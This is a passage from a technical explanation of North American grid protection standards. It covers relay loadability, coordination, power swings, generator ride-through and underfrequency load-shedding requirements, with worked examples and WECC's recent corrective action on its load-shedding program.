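Frequency settings matter even more. Suppose that, in the worked example above, generators supplying 10 percent of the load had tripped at 59 Hz. The shortage would have grown from 25 to 35 percent, more than the 28 percent that the program could shed. A generator's protection needs a delay as well as a low threshold, because frequency keeps falling for several cycles of the current after relays disconnect a block of customers.

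Some generators tripped for reasons other than their settings. At least 17 units tripped after losing a connection, in some cases the one that powered their own pumps and controls. One large unit rode through the swings for over a minute, then tripped when the pressure in its hydraulic controls hit a limit. Investigators got no useful information on why about 40 percent of the generators had tripped, so nobody knows how many would have stayed on with better settings.

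### The loadability standard

Early in 2004, NERC asked owners of lines at 230 kV and above to find every zone 3 relay that could trip on heavy load and fix it by the end of 2005. The Task Force wanted the review to include important 115-kV and 138-kV lines, and zone 2 relays that worked like zone 3. The Michigan utility had already reduced its relay reach setting from 88 to 55 ohms. Since the current needed to trip a relay is voltage divided by reach, the affected lines could now carry 60 percent more current at the same voltage and angle before they tripped.

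NERC then wrote the requirement into a standard, PRC-023, which FERC approved in March 2010. Under its main criterion, a relay must not operate at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, defined for a loading period of about four hours. Owners evaluate the setting at 85 percent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. At that angle, reactive power is 58 percent of real power, which is typical of a grid under severe stress.

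The limit on the relay's reach follows directly:

maximum reach at 30° = (0.85 × V) / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

V is the nominal voltage between two of the line's three conductors, and I is the rating in amperes. Dividing by √3 converts V to the voltage between one conductor and ground. For a 345-kV line rated at 2,000 A, the voltage is 0.85 × 345,000 / √3, or about 169,300 volts, and the current is 3,000 A. The limit is therefore about 56 ohms.

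That number applies only at 30 degrees. A traditional distance relay has a circular characteristic and reaches farthest at the angle of a short circuit, typically about 85 degrees on a large line. A relay that reaches 56 ohms at 30 degrees can reach about 98 ohms at 85 degrees. At a typical 0.6 ohms per mile, that reach covers about 160 miles of line, so the owner of a short or medium line can often comply and still have considerable backup protection.

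Because of the circle, the margin also shrinks if the voltage is lower or the angle is larger than the value assumed in the standard. The table shows when this relay would trip.

| Voltage | Angle | Current that trips the relay | Share of the line's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10° | 7,800 A | 391% |
| 85% | 30° | 3,000 A | 150% |
| 80% | 30° | 2,820 A | 141% |
| 85% | 45° | 2,250 A | 112% |
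| 80% | 45° | 2,110 A | 106% |

The relay has a very large margin in ordinary operation but almost none at 80 percent voltage and a phase angle of 45 degrees, where real and reactive power are equal.

NERC and several utilities argued that the 345-kV lines would not have tripped in 2003 if PRC-023 had been in force. FERC did not accept this. Trees had caused the first three trips, which no relay setting would have prevented. The angle on Sammis-Star was about 27 degrees when it tripped, and a modest change in conditions could have pushed it past 30. FERC said one would have to calculate a compliant setting and check it against the recorded voltage and current to know whether the line would have stayed in service. It warned owners against setting relays from one typical operating point without checking the conditions a relay might meet.

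PRC-023 also lists alternatives for lines that the 150 percent criterion does not suit. An owner may use 115 percent of the line's highest 15-minute rating, or 115 percent of the most power the line could theoretically carry. If a line needs a relay with a longer reach than these allow, the owner may keep that reach, within limits, but must factor 87 percent of the relay's trip current into the line's official rating, so that operators plan around a lower limit. Some transformer overload relays must allow a heavy overload for at least 15 minutes to give operators time to reduce it.

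Modern digital relays can avoid much of the conflict. WECC, a Western reliability organization, pointed out in the rulemaking that these relays' operating zones need not be circular. Engineers can cut away the part of the zone that heavy load enters and keep the full reach toward distant faults.

### Objections and the regulator's replies

Nobody opposed the standard itself, but almost every change FERC wanted met resistance. The main dispute was over lines between 100 and 200 kV. PRC-023 covered these only if regional planners designated them as critical, but FERC had proposed covering all of them unless an owner could justify an exception.

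NERC based its cost estimates on the relay reviews that followed the blackout. Those reviews took over three years and nearly 150,000 hours of work, and cost almost $18 million, plus about $65 million for new or modified equipment. Covering all the smaller lines would mean checking about 53,000 line ends and correcting at least 11,400. NERC expected the corrections to take 5 to 10 years and cost about $590 million. Its own approach would mean checking only 2,400 line ends and correcting about 500.

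FERC dropped the blanket rule but ordered NERC to write a uniform test of which smaller lines are critical. It reasoned that with a good test, both approaches should produce the same list. It rejected the argument that smaller lines rarely cause large blackouts. The loss of 138-kV lines in Ohio had overloaded the Sammis-Star line, and a 2008 failure in Florida had started at 138 kV and spread to 230-kV and 500-kV lines.

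Some utilities also feared that the rule would weaken backup protection. Exelon, which owned utilities in Chicago and Philadelphia, warned that if too many relays had to comply, some would fail to trip when they should, and a small disturbance could grow. This objection was strongest against FERC's separate proposal to fix a maximum reach for backup relays. An impedance setting that limits how much a long line can carry may not limit a short one, so a single maximum would remove protection from some lines for no benefit.

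FERC dropped the fixed maximum and agreed with the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, that an owner must install breaker-failure protection at the substation itself if it cannot cover a stuck breaker from a distant substation and still meet the loadability limit. This equipment detects that a breaker has not opened and signals the breakers next to it to open. It costs more but does not need a long reach, so it largely removes the trade-off behind both the 1965 and 2003 trips.

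### Relay coordination

Loadability rules keep a relay from tripping when there is no fault. Coordination rules apply during a real fault, when several relays detect the same short circuit and only the nearest should act.

Suppose two lines in series run from substation A to B and from B to C, with impedances of 40 and 20 ohms. A short circuit occurs on the second line, 4 ohms beyond B. The relay at B detects it in zone 1 and signals its breaker after 0.02 seconds, and the breaker opens 0.05 seconds later. The relay at A also detects the fault, which is 44 ohms away, because its zone 2 reaches 48 ohms, or 120 percent of its own line's impedance. But its zone 2 delay is 0.4 seconds, and the fault current from A stops after 0.07 seconds, so the relay resets before the delay ends and customers at B keep their supply.

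If the breaker at B sticks, the current continues, so the relay at A acts at 0.4 seconds and its breaker opens at 0.45. The line from A to B is healthy, but disconnecting it is the only way to stop the current from that side.

A relay's reach matters as much as its delay. If A's zone 2 reached 60 ohms, it would cover the whole second line. For a fault near C, beyond B's zone 1, both relays would wait the same 0.4 seconds, and both lines would trip. A zone 3 relay at A that waits one second would leave B about half a second to spare. The Michigan relays that reached far past their lines without delay had no such margin, even for an ordinary fault on a neighboring line.

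The right relay settings change as the grid does. A new power plant raises the current that flows into a nearby short circuit, and a retired one lowers it. Some relays act faster as current rises, so the time gap between two of them can disappear even if nobody changes their settings. The coordination standard, PRC-027, therefore requires owners to have a set process for developing settings and to share proposed settings with the neighbors whose relays they affect. At least every six years, owners must either repeat the coordination study or compare present fault currents with those in the last one. A change of 15 percent or more requires a new study. An auditor can check all of this from documents, but a completed study may still have modeled the wrong fault.

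### Stable power swings

Power swings are surges between groups of generators that a relay can mistake for a fault. If the generators settle, the swing is stable and the lines between them should stay in service.

A simple case with two groups of generators shows why a relay may trip the lines anyway. Both have the same voltage E, an impedance Z separates them, and one runs ahead of the other by an angle δ. The current between them is 2E sin(δ/2) / Z, and the voltage at the midpoint is E cos(δ/2). Dividing voltage by current gives the apparent impedance there:

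apparent impedance = (Z/2) × cot(δ/2)

At 60 degrees this is 0.87 Z. It falls to 0.5 Z at 90 degrees, 0.29 Z at 120 degrees and zero at 180 degrees, where a relay at the midpoint gets the same reading as it would from a short circuit right beside it. A fault changes the reading almost instantly, whereas a swing takes a noticeable fraction of a second, so some relays block tripping if the change is slow enough.

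FERC had asked whether it should require relays that can distinguish stable swings from faults, and phase out the rest. Exelon estimated that this would cost about $110 million for its two utilities' largest lines alone, and said that none of those utilities' traditional relays had ever tripped on a stable swing. Other utilities objected that schemes immune to swings depend on communication, because they compare measurements from both ends of a line. The Edison Electric Institute cited a major disturbance in the Midwest in September 2007 caused by failures in these communication circuits. Exelon added that nobody could have simulated the August 2003 sequence of failures beforehand, so engineers would not have known which swings to prepare for.

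PSEG, a group of New Jersey companies, raised the more basic objection that the blackout may have stopped only because some lines tripped unexpectedly. The separation along the Pennsylvania border lends this some support. But relying on unexpected trips would leave the location of the split to chance, and such trips had enlarged the blackout in Ohio and Michigan.

FERC left stable swings out of PRC-023 but ordered NERC to write a separate standard that would phase out unsuitable relays where necessary. It noted that NERC had advised engineers since 1997, in voluntary guidance, to avoid trips on stable swings. The resulting standard, PRC-026, is much narrower than the general phase-out that utilities had feared. Planners identify the lines, transformers and generators where studies or real events show that swings are a risk. The owners then check that the fast relays on that equipment will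 not trip until the two sides of the system are about 120 degrees out of phase, beyond which generators seldom recover. If a relay fails the check, its owner needs a plan to correct it.

### Generator settings and ride-through

FERC complained in 2010 that generators still had no loadability standard more than six years after the blackout. NERC later submitted one, PRC-025, together with a revised PRC-023. When voltage sags, a healthy generator supplies extra reactive power to support it, but the higher current can trip the generator's own backup relays and remove that support during the sag. PRC-025 therefore sets minimum margins for these relays. For a typical distance relay on a conventional generator, the calculation assumes full real power together with reactive power equal to 150 percent of the generator's rated real power, then adds a 15 percent margin.

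PRC-024 addresses the poor coordination that investigators found in 2003 between load shedding and relays that respond to frequency and voltage. It defines a range of frequencies and durations within which a generator's protection must not disconnect the generator. Under the version in force until September 2026, the protection of a generator on the eastern grid could trip immediately only at 57.8 Hz or below, or at 61.8 Hz or above. At 58.83 Hz, the lowest point in the worked example, it had to wait about two minutes. These limits would not have saved Ontario once its frequency fell to 56 Hz, or kept the nuclear units in western New York connected at 63.4 Hz. They help only if load shedding stops the fall in time, which is more likely if generators stay connected for the first few seconds.

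PRC-024 applies only to protection settings, so a plant whose pumps stall during a voltage dip can disconnect without breaking the rule. The newer PRC-029 is stricter because it requires the whole plant to stay connected and keep operating through defined disturbances. It covers solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms, which connect through electronic inverters. NERC is still drafting comparable rules for data centers, which can also disconnect suddenly.

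Owners must prove that both the design and the operation of their plants comply with PRC-029. According to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, evidence about design can come from simulations and settings, but evidence about operation must come from recordings of actual disturbances. The design duty took effect on October 1, 2026 for plants on the main transmission system and extends to some smaller plants on January 1, 2027. The operating duty starts at each plant only when it has recorders. Half of the older plants on the main system must have them by the end of 2028 and the rest by January 2030, so for several years auditors will often have only documents and simulations to go on.

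Even the design deadline proved difficult to meet. ReliabilityFirst, the enforcement body for much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region, told owners in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) that enforcers may use discretion if a plant misses the deadline, because too few qualified manufacturers and vendors can do the work. Owners of existing plants whose hardware cannot comply have until October 2027 to apply for exemptions.

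NERC was already drafting another exception in May 2026, which Davis (2026) describes as narrow in *Reliability Compliance Update*, a briefing from the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM. Some plants connect through direct-current lines, which use devices called choppers to burn off surplus energy during a voltage dip. A chopper can absorb only a limited amount of heat, so several dips within ten seconds may overload it. The draft would exempt these plants from the rule on repeated dips if their choppers meet a minimum capability.

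### Versions in force, maintenance and wrong operations

The table lists the American versions in force in December 2026.

| Standard | What it covers | Version |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-005 | Maintenance and testing of protection | PRC-005-6 |
| PRC-023 | Loadability of transmission relays | PRC-023-5 since April 2024, or its successor PRC-023-6 |
| PRC-024 | Frequency and voltage settings of conventional generators and some older types of wind turbine | PRC-024-4 since October 2026 |
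| PRC-025 | Loadability of generator relays | PRC-025-2 |
| PRC-026 | Stable power swings | PRC-026-2 since April 2024 |
| PRC-027 | Relay coordination | PRC-027-1 |
| PRC-029 | Ride-through of inverter-based plants | PRC-029-1 since October 2026 |

PRC-023 is the only entry whose current version is uncertain. Certrec, a compliance consultancy, lists PRC-023-5 as enforceable from April 1, 2024. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2021-05 Modifications to PRC-023* (2022), PRC-023-6 replaces it at the start of the first quarter after regulators approve the new version, or on PRC-023-5's effective date if that is later. PRC-023-6 has probably taken effect by now. Coyne's August 2026 schedule shows no new version of PRC-005, PRC-023, PRC-025, PRC-026 or PRC-027 waiting to take effect. Canadian provinces adopt the standards separately. Ontario began enforcing PRC-024-4 on the same day as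 the United States, according to IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026).

A correct setting does not help if the relay is broken, its battery is dead or someone has entered the wrong number. PRC-005 sets maximum intervals for checking relays and the equipment they work with, including sensors, communication links, batteries and breaker trip coils. An older relay that does not monitor itself needs a test at least every six years. A digital relay that continuously checks itself and raises an alarm can go twelve years between tests. Owners with enough similar devices may set their own intervals if few of the devices are found faulty. Auditors can verify compliance with PRC-005 more easily than with most standards, because each device has a due date and a test record. They work from standard worksheets, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) announced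 new ones for PRC-024-4 and PRC-029-1 five months before those standards took effect.

Utilities must also investigate each time their protection operates and report the cases in which it operated wrongly, called misoperations. By NERC's count, misoperations have fallen from roughly 10 percent of all operations in the early 2010s to around 7 percent. The count includes relays that failed to trip or tripped too slowly, as well as the more common unnecessary trips. The decline suggests that utilities are learning from their investigations, but they were also replacing old relays with digital ones during this period, and the figures cannot separate the effect of the standards from that of the new equipment.

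An annual rate is also a poor guide to the risk of another cascade. Most relay operations happen one at a time during storms, and an unnecessary trip has little effect on a strong grid. In 2003, fourteen important lines tripped within five minutes because their relays shared a weakness that had rarely mattered until the whole region was under stress at once.

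## Load shedding as a binding and testable standard

Utilities across the Northeast had automatic load shedding in 2003, but no binding rule specified how well it had to perform. PRC-006 now does, by limiting how far frequency and voltage may stray in a computer simulation of a severe shortage. Planners may choose any design that stays within those limits, whereas the relay standards prescribe settings.

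### How the standard became binding

NERC's first load-shedding standard, PRC-006-0, dates from April 2005. It required regional organizations to write their own programs and assess them every five years. When FERC reviewed NERC's standards in 2007, it neither approved this one nor sent it back. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014), FERC considered it a "fill-in-the-blank" standard because it referred to regional procedures that NERC had not submitted. FERC approved companion standards that required utilities to plan for load shedding, supply data about it and analyze its performance after an event. For several years, utilities had a legal duty to have these programs and report on them, but there was no common measure of whether a program was good enough.

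NERC submitted a full rewrite in March 2011. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in May 2012 as the first national standard to set common performance characteristics for load-shedding programs. FERC (2020) approved the current version, PRC-006-5, which took effect on April 1, 2021. Its successor, PRC-006-6, is in preparation and mainly concerns the western grid.

### Duties of planners and owners

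The standard divides the work between planning coordinators, which study the future grid in each area, and the utilities that own the relays. An owner "arms" load by putting a feeder under the control of a relay that will disconnect it at a set frequency.

| Requirement | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | Planner | Identify the islands that the program must be able to save |
| R3 | Planner | Design a program that keeps each island within the limits for an imbalance of up to 25 percent |
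| R4 | Planner | Retest the design by simulation at least every five years |
| R5, R13 | Planner | Coordinate designs and event reviews with planners who share an island |
| R6–R8 | Both | Keep a database of the program up to date and share it |
| R9 | Owner | Arm the load that the program specifies |
| R10 | Transmission owner | Automatically switch lines, capacitors and reactors if the program needs this to hold voltage down |
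| R11, R12 | Planner | Assess a real event within one year and, if it exposed flaws, reassess the design within two years of the event |
| R14 | Planner | Answer owners' written comments before finalizing the program |
| R15 | Planner | Write a corrective action plan if the design fails |

The islands must include one that covers the planner's whole region or the whole interconnected grid, as well as any smaller ones that past events or studies suggest. R3 covers shortages of "up to" 25 percent, so a program also has to cope with smaller shortages, such as 10 percent. A program that sheds load too readily may pass the test for the larger shortage but fail the test for the smaller one.

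### The performance curves

In each simulation, frequency must stay between two curves for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. The standard, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, defines the curves as follows, where t is the time in seconds since the disturbance began and logarithms are base 10.

Lower limit:

- 58.0 Hz for the first 2 seconds
- 0.575 log(t) + 57.83 Hz from 2 to 60 seconds
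- 59.3 Hz after that

Upper limit:

- 61.8 Hz for the first 4 seconds
- −0.686 log(t) + 62.21 Hz from 4 to 30 seconds
- 60.7 Hz after that

The band is widest at the start, when load shedding has barely begun, and narrows as the program and the generators' own controls take effect.

| Time | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 58.00 Hz | 61.80 Hz |
| 4 s | 58.18 Hz | 61.80 Hz |
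| 10 s | 58.41 Hz | 61.52 Hz |
| 30 s | 58.68 Hz | 61.20 Hz |
| 60 s | 58.85 Hz | 60.70 Hz |
| Later | 59.30 Hz | 60.70 Hz |

A second pair of curves lies at least 0.2 Hz outside the first. It starts at 57.8 Hz on the low side and 62.2 Hz on the high side. If a large generator's protection would trip it inside these outer curves, the planner must include that trip in the simulation. Planners can ignore trip settings farther out, because the frequency never reaches them in a simulation that passes. The standard addresses the problem of generators that disconnected too early in 2003 by requiring the program to shed enough load for the grid to survive such trips. PRC-024 covers the prohibition on early trips themselves.

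The remaining limit applies to volts per hertz, the ratio of voltage to frequency, with each measured as a fraction of its normal value. This ratio determines how strongly the iron cores of generators and transformers are magnetized, and they overheat if it is too high. At the connections of generating units above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly 20 MW) and plants above 75 MVA, the ratio must not exceed 1.18 for more than two seconds in total, or 1.10 for more than 45 seconds in total.

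Load shedding can raise the ratio of voltage to frequency, because voltage tends to rise when lines suddenly lose much of their load, while frequency is still low. At 58.8 Hz, 98 percent of normal, a voltage only 8 percent above normal gives a ratio of 1.10. A program can therefore stop the fall in frequency and still fail the test, which is why R10 may require transmission owners to switch off equipment that supports voltage.

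### Testing the worked example

We can now test the earlier program, with its four stages of 7 percent and delay of 0.2 seconds, against the same limits. Its three traces all began with a 25 percent shortage, left out generator controls, and differed only in the inertia constant H.

| H | Lowest frequency | Distance from the 58.0 Hz floor | Upper limit without generator control |
|---|---|---|---|
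| 4 s | 58.83 Hz | 0.83 Hz above | Exceeded after about 12.5 s |
| 2 s | 58.49 Hz | 0.49 Hz above | Exceeded after about 7.4 s |
| 1 s | 57.74 Hz | 0.26 Hz below | Already failed |

With H at 1 second, frequency reaches the 58.0 Hz floor just as the first customers lose power, and keeps falling. It rises back above the floor less than half a second later, but the standard does not allow even a short dip. The earlier calculation counted this island as surviving because frequency stayed above 57.5 Hz. But frequency also fell below 57.8 Hz, where the older version of PRC-024 let eastern generators trip immediately. The 58.0 Hz floor leaves a small margin above that point.

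A planner could make the design pass without shedding any more load. If faster relays and breakers cut the delay by three cycles of the current, from 0.2 to 0.15 seconds, the lowest frequency would rise to 58.11 Hz, which is above the floor. Raising the thresholds might also work.

The other two traces stay above the floor but later rise too high, because the 3 percent surplus left after the last stage keeps pushing frequency up. With H at 4 seconds, frequency rises by 0.225 Hz per second and crosses the upper curve at about 61.45 Hz. The natural response of load would not keep it below that curve. Even if load grew by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in frequency, frequency would settle near 61.25 Hz, above the 60.7 Hz limit that applies after 30 seconds.

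Generators have to reduce their output by about 4 percent to remove the surplus. Governors are commonly set so that a 5 percent change in frequency would move a generator through its whole output range, so a rise of roughly 0.12 Hz above normal should be enough if most generators respond. The test result therefore depends on how the planner models governors as well as on the load-shedding program.

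The program performs worse in the earlier case of over-shedding, a 15 percent shortage with H at 1 second. Frequency reaches the upper limit of 61.8 Hz less than half a second after it passes 60 Hz, before governors can do much. Adding more load to the program would help in a 25 percent shortage but make this case worse.

### Evidence and severity levels

Auditors check compliance almost entirely from records. For the design and its retests, the planner produces dated reports, simulation models and results. For R9, the owner produces spreadsheets that list the load on each armed feeder and the relay settings. Planners and owners generally keep this evidence from the last audit onward, and planners keep event assessments for six calendar years. Enforcers can also use spot checks, self-certification, complaints and investigations.

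Planners must update the database behind these records every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between updates. They must send it to any other planner on the same interconnected grid within 30 days of a request, so that the other planner can repeat a simulation if it doubts the result. The standard doesn't require auditors to repeat simulations.

If an owner has armed too little load, the shortfall determines the severity level of the violation.

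| Share of the required load that the owner armed | Severity |
|---|---|
| 95% to just under 100% | Lower |
| 90% to just under 95% | Moderate |
| 85% to just under 90% | High |
| Under 85% | Severe |

Suppose a program requires a utility with 1,000 MW of load to arm 28 percent of it, or 280 MW. If the utility has armed 270 MW, it has met 96 percent of the requirement, which is a violation of lower severity. At 235 MW it has met 84 percent, and the violation is severe. Any shortfall is a violation, but the scale treats a utility whose feeders carry slightly less load than expected less severely than one that has left out a whole stage.

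Other requirements use cruder scales. For R3, severity depends on how many of the three limits (low frequency, high frequency and volts per hertz) the program breaks in simulation. One is moderate, two is high, and three is severe. A dip to 57.9 Hz therefore gets the same grade as a total collapse in frequency, if the other two limits are met. The R4 grade depends on how many of seven required items the simulation left out, and the R11 grade depends on how many months late the event assessment was. Failing to update the database is always severe.

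Each requirement also has a fixed risk factor, based on how much harm a violation could do to the grid. The factor is high for designing, testing, arming and correcting the program, medium for identifying islands and reviewing events, and lower for handling data. Missing a database deadline can therefore be a severe violation of a low-risk requirement. Enforcers consider both the risk factor and the severity of the violation when they set a penalty.

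### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody tests load shedding by cutting off customers, because a live test would have to create a power shortage and black out more than a quarter of a region. The compliance evidence therefore consists of a simulation, a list of armed feeders and, under PRC-005, maintenance records for the relays. This evidence can show that the design works in the model and that the equipment exists, but not that the model resembles the grid on the day of a disturbance. In its 2011 proposal, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission warned that an inaccurate model may produce a program that does not perform as intended. Planners usually validate models by comparing simulations with recorded events, but large shortages in islands are rare, so few recordings exist for the conditions that matter most here.

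Only a real event provides a full test. R11 then requires the planner to assess both the equipment and the program as a whole, but only if an island formed and its frequency fell below the first threshold. In 2011 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission asked what planners should do if frequency fell that far without an island forming, since relays might have failed to operate and the event would still be informative. The current requirement still applies only if an island formed.

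The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also worried that planners might overlook generators that are large enough to count but not directly connected to the main transmission system. If these generators kept running and the planner had not accounted for them, the program could shed too much load. The utilities' trade association said the standard already captured about 95 percent of utility-owned capacity. A group of smaller utilities called the benefit of adding the rest "infinitesimal", and Florida's reliability organization said the missing amount was well within a good program's margin of error. NERC added that planners' models generally included these generators. The commission accepted this and ordered no change.

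That was a reasonable answer for a few mid-sized plants in 2012, but rooftop solar has since made the question harder. Suppose homes and businesses in an island use 1,000 MW and their own solar panels supply 300 MW. The grid has to deliver the remaining 700 MW, but its power plants produce only 525 MW, which leaves a shortage of 175 MW. That is 25 percent of the 700 MW, the largest shortage the program must survive. If the shortage is measured against the full 1,000 MW instead, it is only 17.5 percent, and the program would have to survive a shortage of 250 MW to meet the 25 percent requirement. The first method also fails if solar panels cover all the demand, because the grid then delivers nothing and the percentage would require dividing by zero.

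*Underfrequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* (Anderst, 2025) describes a NERC working group's proposal to settle this by counting customers' full consumption as load and their solar output as generation. The armed load changes by the hour, but the spreadsheet shows one figure, so a separate proposal would require owners to monitor in real time what share of their load is armed at each stage, and planners to allow for the variation in their simulations. An auditor could then compare the program with what was armed on a given afternoon, which would be much stronger evidence than an annual list.

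Load armed for automatic shedding can also be unavailable when it is needed. Operators sometimes cut customers by hand during a shortage, and a feeder they have already disconnected cannot help when frequency falls. In 2011 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission pointed out that the two proposed standards, one for automatic and one for manual shedding, did not require utilities to use separate feeders for each. Later rules for emergency operations require operators to keep the overlap small.

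### Why planners choose the thresholds

The standard fixes the result and lets planners adapt the settings, because identical settings would give different results in different places. In the worked example, the same four stages meet the 58.0 Hz floor with one level of inertia and fail with another. The mix of generators, the likely islands and the speed of older breakers also vary. The drawback is that compliance depends on a complex simulation. A uniform national list of thresholds and percentages would be simpler to audit, since an inspector could compare each relay with the list.

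WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025) describes two load-shedding programs within a single possible island of the western grid. The program of the Western Power Pool, a group of northwestern utilities, starts earlier and sheds load in equal blocks, while WECC's own program starts later and sheds more in total.

| Stage | Western Power Pool plan | WECC plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% at 59.3 Hz | 5.3% at 59.1 Hz |
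| 2 | 5.6% at 59.2 Hz | 5.9% at 58.9 Hz |
| 3 | 5.6% at 59.0 Hz | 6.5% at 58.7 Hz |
| 4 | 5.6% at 58.8 Hz | 6.7% at 58.5 Hz |
| 5 | 5.6% at 58.6 Hz | 6.7% at 58.3 Hz |
| Total | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Both plans also set a further 6 percent of load to be shed if frequency stalls at a low level without falling to the next threshold. Relays under both plans respond to the same frequency, so planners have to simulate the two plans together. PRC-006 therefore has a regional variance, a set of substitute requirements, that requires western planners to adopt one coordinated program and test it jointly. Elsewhere, planners who share an island may test separately and send each other recommendations.

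Quebec has a variance for physical reasons. It is a separate interconnected grid, and its planners found no part of it that could plausibly survive as an island short of power, so a 25 percent imbalance would be an arbitrary test. The variance lists extreme events to simulate, such as the loss of an entire power station, of every line leaving a substation, or of all the lines that share a corridor. It also lets frequency settle as low as 59.0 Hz. Under the usual limit of 59.3 Hz, Quebec would have had to raise the threshold of its anti-stall relays, which NERC explains would often cut off customers without making the system more reliable. In its *Notice of Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC asked Quebec's regulator to adopt the change.

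In the Northeast, a regional standard applies alongside PRC-006. FERC's *Regional Reliability Standard PRC-006-NPCC-1* (2013) approved its first version, which places duties on generator owners as well as planners and distribution utilities.

NERC and WECC's *Joint Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) explains that a regional difference must either be stricter than the continental rule or follow from a physical difference in the grid. Quebec's lower settling frequency is more lenient, so it must be justified by a physical difference in its grid.

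### Deadlines for corrections

The version of the load-shedding standard that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in 2012 required planners to find flaws but did not state when anyone had to fix them. If a real event exposed a deficiency, the planner had two years from the event to reassess the design. FERC had objected in 2011 that this seemed too long, because the grid would remain exposed to another event in the meantime. It also said that NERC had given no reason for choosing two years, and asked how soon after the event owners would have to make the corrections.

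NERC had replied that the time needed would depend on the size of the problem, and that utilities had to budget for the work. FERC let the two years stand but ordered NERC to state explicitly that owners must follow the planner's schedule for corrections. NERC did this in the next version, PRC-006-2, which FERC approved in March 2015. If a planner's design fails, the new R15 requires the planner to write a corrective action plan with a timetable. Revised wording in R9 and R10 binds owners to that timetable, so an owner that misses a date is in violation, just as if it had failed to arm load under the original program.

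The deadlines in R15 apply only to writing the plan, which the planner must finish within two years of a real event or, after a routine retest, by the end of the five-year testing cycle. The planner decides how long the actual work may take. BC Hydro, the main utility in British Columbia, raised this in late 2025 when WECC proposed to copy R15 into the western variance. It argued that the wording might not satisfy FERC's original order because it doesn't limit how long a correction can take. WECC's *Response to Comments* says in reply that FERC had approved the continental version with its open-ended timeline and that the time needed varies with the complexity of the fix. Both points are fair, but an auditor can only check whether owners kept to the schedule, so even a ten-year schedule would pass.

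### A failed test in the West

The western program failed its simulations for years. WECC's tests split the grid into a northern island, which includes western Canada, and a southern one. In its *Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2022), WECC reported that two simulations of a 25 percent imbalance under heavy summer load did not run to the end. Voltages dropped extremely low in several areas and further islands formed, and WECC concluded that the program "may not conform" to PRC-006-5. In 2025, WECC reviewed its records and found that simulated frequency had fallen below 58.0 Hz in the assessments of 2019, 2021 and 2023. Some generators had also exceeded the volts-per-hertz limits in every simulation of the latest assessment.

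One likely reason was that the relays covered too little load. In the 2023 summer model, they covered only 25.6 percent of the northern island's load, while the two plans called for 28 and 31.1 percent. That is 91 percent of the smaller requirement, which would be a moderate shortfall on the R9 scale, and 82 percent of the larger one, which would be severe. The scale applies to individual owners rather than whole islands, so these ratings only indicate the size of the gap. Some relays and breakers in the model also took longer than the 14 cycles, or 0.23 seconds, that the program allows.

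The shortfall may have existed only in the model. Identifiers for loads and lines often change from one model to the next, and the new model can then lose the link between a load and the relay that should disconnect it. The shortfall may also have been seasonal. Utilities checked their armed load at their own annual peak, which in the north usually comes in winter, so a northern utility could comply then and still have too little load armed in summer.

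WECC's corrective action plan covered 32 planning organizations and had three phases, starting with the cheapest. Engineers would first correct the model. If the model still failed, planners would add relays to the simulated northern grid until it met the existing percentages, and owners would install those relays if the simulation then passed. WECC would raise the percentages only as a last resort. Owners had until September 27, 2026 to install any relays, two years after the work group identified the deficiency. WECC noted that by then seven and a half years would have passed since its last valid report.

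The first phase included changes to the test as well as the data. WECC suggested delaying the loss of some northern generation in the simulation, because removing a quarter of the supply at once strains the software as well as the simulated grid. It wanted the delay to be as short as possible, and frequency still had to fall far enough to trigger the last stages of both plans. A staggered loss may well be more realistic, since generators in 2003 tripped over several seconds, but it also makes the test easier.

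By July 2025 the results had improved, but Anderst reported that frequency still dipped below 58 Hz. WECC reports that the next assessment, by the software company PowerWorld, simulated shortages of 10, 20 and 25 percent in both islands, under heavy and light load. This assessment, finished on January 27, 2026, met the frequency requirement. Anderst (2026) reports in *Under Frequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* that correcting the simulation had been enough, so the work group closed the plan in February without requiring the other two phases.

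The program therefore passed without anyone having to install a relay. If the earlier models were wrong, this was the right outcome, and it spared utilities an expensive fix to a problem that did not exist. But engineers look hardest for errors when a simulation fails, so they are less likely to find an error that wrongly produces a pass. The standard requires planners to keep evidence of the result but sets no minimum accuracy for the model, so an auditor cannot easily tell a corrected model from one that engineers adjusted until it passed.

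During this work, WECC also discovered that R15 did not apply in the West. In 2020, NERC and WECC had told FERC that R15 had no role there because the variance replaced all the requirements that trigger R15. They did not add an equivalent duty to the variance, an omission that Anderst later called inadvertent. Western planners wrote their corrective action plan even though the variance did not explicitly require one.

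WECC's *Final Ballot Results* (2026) recorded unanimous weighted support in April for adding the duty. WECC's *Unofficial Comment Form* (2026) invited comments until June 4 on when it should take effect. The proposed date is the first day of the quarter after regulators approve it.

Some generators still exceeded the volts-per-hertz limits when the work group approved its assessment in January 2026. According to WECC's *UFLSWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group decided to write to the organizations responsible. It also planned to discuss collecting data on armed load for winter, summer and light spring conditions, which would show whether a utility that complies at its winter peak has enough load armed during the rest of the year.

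## Controlled separation into islands

Engineers designed the western grid to split into a northern and a southern island in an emergency, so WECC tests its load-shedding program on both. According to WECC's *2015 UFLS Report* (2015), an automatic scheme called WECC-1 separates them. Most islands in the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 formed by accident.

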